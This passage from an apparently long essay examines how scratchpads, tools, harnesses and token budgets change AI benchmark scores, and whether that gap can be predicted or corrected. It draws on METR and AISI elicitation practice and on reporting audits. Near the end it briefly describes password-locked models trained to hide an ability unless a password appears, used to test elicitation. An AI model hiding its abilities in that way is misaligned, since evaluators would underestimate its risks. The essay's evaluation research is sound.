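Whether a tool is equipment therefore depends on what the test measures. A calculator is equipment in a physics exam, but it supplies the answers in an arithmetic exam. For the Tower of Hanoi, a Python interpreter is equipment if the test measures whether a model can find a method and express it. If the test measures whether the model can carry out a method step by step, the interpreter does that for the model. An exact solver, like the one Guo and colleagues provided for their puzzles, would do for the model what either test measures.

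Testing an aid on new tasks is a good way to tell whether it supports a model's general ability or supplies lessons about particular tasks. Malach and colleagues gave small models a search command that listed every place where a pattern occurred in their own text. The models still had to decide what to search for and how to combine the results, and they could solve logic problems larger than those they had trained on. The harness that Lin and colleagues developed on Terminal-Bench helped there but hardly at all on SWE-bench Verified, so some of its value evidently came from lessons about the tasks used to develop it.

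The same approach could narrow the Hanoi dispute. A tester could change the rules until no published program fits, for example by forbidding certain disks on one peg, and then let the model use an interpreter. A correct program would be hard to explain as recall, so this test would answer the main objection of Apple's researchers. It would also evaluate the system Chan wants to judge.

### Which target each position fits

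The position of Apple's researchers makes sense if the goal is to measure unaided performance, although they count work with a scratchpad as unaided. It suits a researcher who wants to know how reliably a model follows a long procedure, but it is little help in judging a product that comes with an interpreter.

Chollet's position is compatible with tool-assisted performance, as long as the tools contain no knowledge of the test. This condition matters most to users whose work differs from the benchmark, because hints written for its tasks won't help them.

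The coupled-system position fits equipped performance when the tester fixes the tools, because the score then measures the model and those tools together. If the tester may attach anything to the model, the position fits best attainable performance, and even hints count as part of the system. A company that wants to know what a determined attacker could do with its model should include hints in its tests, because an attacker who knows the subject can write them too.

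## Is the gap regular enough to predict and correct for?

The gap between static and aided scores is regular enough to correct for when the test, the aid and the line of models stay the same, but the evidence doesn't support applying a correction from one test or aid to another. To predict aided scores from static ones, an evaluator needs the gap to be regular in four ways. The aid should never lower the score. The size of the gap should be predictable from known features of the task. The gap should leave the ranking of models unchanged, since otherwise each model needs its own correction. It should also be stable over time, because evaluators measure a correction on existing models and want to use it on new ones.

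### Aids that lower the score

Scratchpads and tools usually raise scores, but they sometimes lower them. Access to Python raised the scores of both TRICE models on all five sets of competition problems, and room to write out its reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek V3.2's score on ARC-AGI-1. But Qwen 3 30B lost 57 points on Countdown when it was given a code interpreter, and four models did better on text matrices with their reasoning switched off.

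Some of these losses shrink with practice, as Qwen 3 30B's did after it was given two worked examples, so it is reasonable to expect a positive gap only when the model has learned to use the aid.

Some studies score models in a way that rules out a negative gap. McFadyen and colleagues gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger token budgets than usual and up to 999 submissions per task. A model earned credit as soon as it submitted a right answer, and later wrong answers didn't cancel it, so the score could not fall as the budget grew. In the condition without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who takes the last answer could therefore get a worse one by letting the model continue.

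### Predicting the size from the task and the aid

McFadyen and colleagues' results also show that the size of the gap depends as much on the aid as on the task. The table compares the gain from continuing past the budget that published tests normally use with the gain from submitting more than once. Both gains come from the same runs and are averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Points gained beyond the usual budget | Points gained by resubmitting |
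|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, a larger budget added almost nothing, while resubmitting added 14 points. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain because they come from only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points.

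AISI, which ran these experiments, also describes the gain on the two software benchmarks as about 25 per cent, but it measures that gain from a budget of one million tokens, and published tests may allow 7 or 16 million. The same runs therefore support either a large correction or almost none, depending on the budget behind the score.

When the test and the aid stay the same, one model's gain can predict the next model's gain quite well. Developers have published scores with and without tools for successive Claude models on three tests. The table uses the earlier model's gain to predict the later model's score with tools in two ways, by adding the same number of points and by removing the same share of errors.

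| Test | Later model | Without tools | Predicted from equal points | Predicted from equal share of errors | Actual score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 75 | 91 | 82.8 | 83 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73 | 98 | 91.8 | 92 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 64.5 |

Assuming that the same share of errors is removed for each model works very well on two tests and predicts a score two points too high on the third. But three pairs of models from one company are little evidence, and the method fails badly on ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction recovered 29 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's missing score on the public games. Recovering the same share would have put GPT-6 Astra at about 74 per cent, but it scored 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games.

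The share of errors that tools remove also varies too much between tests to predict one test's figure from another's, so an evaluator has to run a test with tools at least once before extrapolating from it.

### Four likely predictors

The length of the chain of dependent steps has the best support as a predictor. Theorems explain why long chains are a problem for a model that answers at once, and accuracy fell with the number of swaps in Guo and colleagues' puzzles and with the number of linked facts in Subramani's questions. AISI adds evidence from 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any AI agent used to succeed. The relationship follows a power law:

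tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and static tests are an extreme case because their budgets are small. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

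The variation around this trend is large, so the trend is a poor guide to any single task. AISI's rounded examples also don't quite match its formula. The examples give thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, but with b at most 1, a task sixty times as long should need at most sixty times as many tokens. Human time is an imperfect stand-in for the number of dependent steps, as Subramani's questions showed.

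A second predictor is whether the task depends on information that the system can't look up again. In Lencevicius's controlled test, dropping a fact did harm only when the model couldn't check it again. This is strong but narrow support. The tasks were artificial, and the evidence from real games comes from only four games.

The need for exact arithmetic was a good predictor of the gap for older models such as GPT-4, which failed at the sums in large matrices. It is a weaker predictor now that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra can pass an arithmetic test without writing anything down. It still matters in long calculations, where its effect is hard to separate from that of the number of steps.

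The gap can't be larger than the distance between the unaided score and 100, but a low unaided score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one ARC-AGI-3 game even with a harness that brought it close to full marks on another.

Feedback may also belong on this list. AISI says that extra computation seems to help most where an agent can check its work, as in code, cybersecurity and maths. McFadyen and colleagues tested one kind of feedback by telling models whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but it made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, this may be because the models could already run their own checks.

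Explaining a gap afterwards is easier than predicting it. Starace recorded predictions before comparing three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions. One sensible prediction was that a harness that plans before acting would help most on questions with attached files. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and that result disappeared once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. The test was weak because it had only 16 such questions and because two of the models already got all the harder ones right with the basic harness.

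### Whether models keep their places

An evaluator who only wants to choose the best model may not need to know the size of the gap, as long as every model gains enough to keep its rank. Rankings hold up better than scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses to test whether a few tasks could replace a full benchmark. In the most relevant check, a method learned from all but one harness, then used a subset of tasks to predict the full scores of agents in the remaining harness.

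The predictions were much more accurate for agents' rankings than for their scores. With the best method of choosing tasks, the predicted and actual rankings agreed on about 90 per cent of pairs of agents. The predicted scores accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in actual scores, compared with 90 per cent in the easiest check. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were worse than guessing the average for every agent, though the predicted and actual rankings still agreed closely.

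The study shows only that a ranking can be right while the scores behind it are badly off. It doesn't show that a static test ranks models in the same order as a test with tools, because each agent's subset and full scores came from the same harness, and the tasks in the subset also counted towards the full score.

Rankings of similar models are much less stable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o on 15 customer-service tasks in four harnesses. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one harness, tied with Sonnet in another, came between them in a third and finished last in the fourth. Each model's score varied by three or four tasks between its best and worst harness. But when the researchers repeated one of Sonnet's tests with identical settings, its score rose from 11 tasks to 13. Chance could therefore explain much of the change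 in rankings, and 15 tasks are too few to separate it from the effect of the harness.

The same help can also affect models differently. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) prompted three leading models to help users check their answers. The prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. The scores measured how well the answers supported checking, not whether they were correct, so the result applies to accuracy only by analogy.

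A static ranking is therefore a fair guide when models' scores are far apart, but when the scores are close, the choice of aid can decide the order. For example, TRICE-30B moved ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 by using Python.

### Change from one generation to the next

Training could shrink the gap by teaching models to work without aids they once needed. This has happened on easy tests such as grade-school maths, where written reasoning can now add very little to Astra's score. Training can also widen the gap, because newer models learn to use aids better.

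Starace's results show both patterns. The table gives the difference between the best and worst harness for three Claude models, ordered from least to most capable, excluding runs affected by the software fault.

| Model | Easier GAIA questions | Harder GAIA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

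On the easier questions, the harness mattered less for more capable models, as Starace had predicted. On the harder questions, it mattered most for Opus, the most capable model. Neither pattern is certain. With the faulty runs included, Sonnet had the smallest gap at both difficulty levels. The basic harness also had different tools from the other two, and Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off, which isn't how most people use Opus on hard problems.

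These three models differ in strength but date from about the same time, so they are only a substitute for a series of generations. The best evidence would come from running the same benchmark with and without the same tool on many successive models. The published scores with and without tools for Claude models cover only two or three models per test, all within about a year. On those tests, the gap in points shrank as the unaided score rose.

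The longest controlled comparison varies the budget instead of the tools. McFadyen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 in the same harness. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept gaining. Newer models reliably solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which also included AISI's set of hacking challenges. On tasks they could solve, newer models succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four of the six.

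AISI measures progress on those hacking challenges by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours at the current frontier. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

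This makes a fixed correction go out of date quickly. AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months. If the small-budget horizon kept doubling at that rate while the large-budget horizon grew 60 per cent faster, the correction factor between the two would nearly triple every year. The calculation is rough, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a slightly longer period than the 60 per cent figure.

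AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### How evaluators try to close the gap

Evaluators who want an accurate aided score mostly try to reduce the gap instead of estimating it. In METR's 2024 example guidelines, an evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and equips it with the best available harness, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. The evaluator then studies the model's failures on practice tasks and fixes what can be fixed before running the real test.

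METR separates spurious failures, such as submitting unchecked work, from real ones. It also has a category for trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. One example of a trade-off is a model that does mental arithmetic when it could have written code.

Evaluators may fix spurious failures in the real test and rerun the task, or count those runs as successes. If a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and transcripts show that 15 of the failures were spurious, the evaluator could report 55 passes. This correction depends on what went wrong in each run, so it can differ between tests and models. It may be too generous, since some of the 15 runs might have failed later for another reason. METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

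METR has since checked whether its own harnesses limit models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and it ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then resampled the results to estimate how much chance affected them. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5 per cent.

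Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens hardly changed its time horizon. AISI found that larger budgets help, but it started from 2.5 million tokens, so the two results are compatible. A budget correction matters most when the original budget was small.

AISI published its elicitation protocol as a checklist in 2025. Under the protocol, researchers should set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They should also fix obvious failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly and try the full range of prompting techniques. Researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed work. The protocol also covers who might misuse the model, since a skilled attacker with a large budget can elicit more from it than an amateur can.

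UK AISI explains in a post on cybersecurity tests that too small a token budget underestimates a model, while too large a budget wastes money on tokens that add nothing. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving additional tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

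### Adding a safety margin

The simpler correction of adding a fixed margin to every score would not work, because the gains vary too much. A ten-point margin would be far too large for a bigger budget on SWE-Bench Pro, which added 0.3 points, and about right for tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which added 5.5 to 10.8. It would be too small for tools on Chartography, which added 19 and 25. A margin large enough to cover the 58-point gain on GDP.pdf would push any score above 42 per cent past 100. Working in logits prevents impossible scores, but the gains from tools still range from about 0.23 logits for Claude Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam to 2.8 for Claude Fable 5 on GDP.pdf.

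A fixed margin is therefore a poor estimate of performance with scratchpads and tools, but it can still help in deciding whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator who prefers a false alarm to a missed danger can base the margin on the largest gap seen on similar tasks, though safe models will then sometimes appear dangerous.

Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should evaluate them with state-of-the-art elicitation, using the tools and harness that people are likely to use and at least as much effort as a realistic attacker could make. When developers set the level of risk they will accept, they should include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, evaluations that failed to draw out the model's full ability. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

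METR used a six-month margin in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the trend in time horizons aggressively over that period and judged that further development would still pose low risk if trends held. It also relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities.

A six-month margin could be too small if the evaluator has elicited the model poorly. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a larger budget alone multiplied the frontier horizon by seven. METR's own tests use larger budgets than AISI's smaller one, so METR should need less of its margin to make up for a tight budget.

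Evaluators can check a margin after setting it. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. Another team can then try to improve on the score, and later results can show whether the projection was right. METR also suggests that evaluators test their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses an ability they know the model has, it could miss others.

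*The Elicitation Game* uses models of this kind to compare elicitation techniques. It notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. The gap can therefore grow even if the model doesn't change, so a margin that was large enough at release may later be too small.

### How often researchers state the settings

To correct a published score, a reader has to know which aids the model had, and most researchers don't report this. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used an AI model to extract the settings from each paper's abstract and, where available, its full text. The table gives the share of papers that reported each item, counting only papers to which the item applied.

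| Information | Where the researchers looked | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| How they prompted the model | Full text | 71.9 per cent |
| Whether reasoning was on | Full text (111 of 524 papers) | 21.2 per cent |
| Whether reasoning was on | Abstract (23 of 1,044 papers) | 2.2 per cent |
| Date of the evaluation | Full text (877 of 4,757 papers) | 18.4 per cent |
| Whether the model had tools | Full text | 5.6 per cent |
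| Every setting that applied | Full text (36 of 3,052 papers) | 1.2 per cent |

The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6 per cent for those published in 2023 to 3 per cent for those from 2026. The full-text figures come from the quarter of papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain in readable form, which has a larger share of medical and educational research than the whole set. A separate audit they cite, of 159 medical papers in leading journals, found that a similarly low 6.3 per cent reported whether the model had web access.

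Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A reader who learns that "AI" failed at a diagnosis often can't tell whether the model was allowed to reason or search. They propose that every paper state the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure and whether reasoning was on, which would take about two sentences.

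### Why the losses don't simply multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how far a poorly equipped test could fall below the best available score. They start with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting. They then imagine nine successive downgrades, such as turning reasoning off or removing tools, and estimate the share of the score that survives each one. Multiplying the nine shares gives

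G = G₁ × G₂ × … × G₉ ≈ 0.12

so the final score is about 9.9 per cent. The calculation shows how modest losses add up. Nine steps that each keep 90 per cent of the score together keep only 39 per cent.

They present the 0.12 as an illustration, and it can't serve as a correction. They interpolated six of the nine shares from the nearest public comparisons, and only the other three come from direct measurements on the benchmark. Four of the steps, including all three measured ones, also change the model.

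| Change the step represents | Share of score kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Harness | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four shares multiply to 0.29, so more than half of the drop comes from steps that combine a loss of equipment with a weaker model. The harness figure may still be about right. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on the same benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot, also a ratio of 0.53.

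Multiplying the shares assumes that the losses are independent, so that removing tools lowers the score by the same fraction whether or not the model can reason. The assumption fails when two aids can replace each other. Suppose a model can do a calculation either in writing or with Python. Removing either one might leave 90 per cent of its score, so the product predicts 81 per cent without both. The real score could be far lower, because the model has lost both ways of doing the calculation. Notes and saved reasoning seemed to replace each other on ARC-AGI-3.

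The error goes in the other direction when one aid depends on another. A harness that helps a model plan its searches is useless without a search engine. Removing the harness after the search engine therefore causes no further loss, but the product counts the loss twice.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the settings interact and can compensate for one another. Elsewhere they draw each setting as a ceiling, with the lowest one determining the limit. In that case, the share kept would equal the smallest of the nine factors, which the four known shares and the overall product put between about 0.42 and 0.53. That is roughly four times the 0.12 they get by multiplying the factors, and it would give a final score of 34 to 43 per cent instead of about 10 per cent.

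Choosing between them would take experiments on the same model that remove aids one at a time and together. In a preliminary write-up for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried to forecast how much tools, harnesses and further training would add to models over time. They similarly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that finding out how well different aids combine should be a priority.
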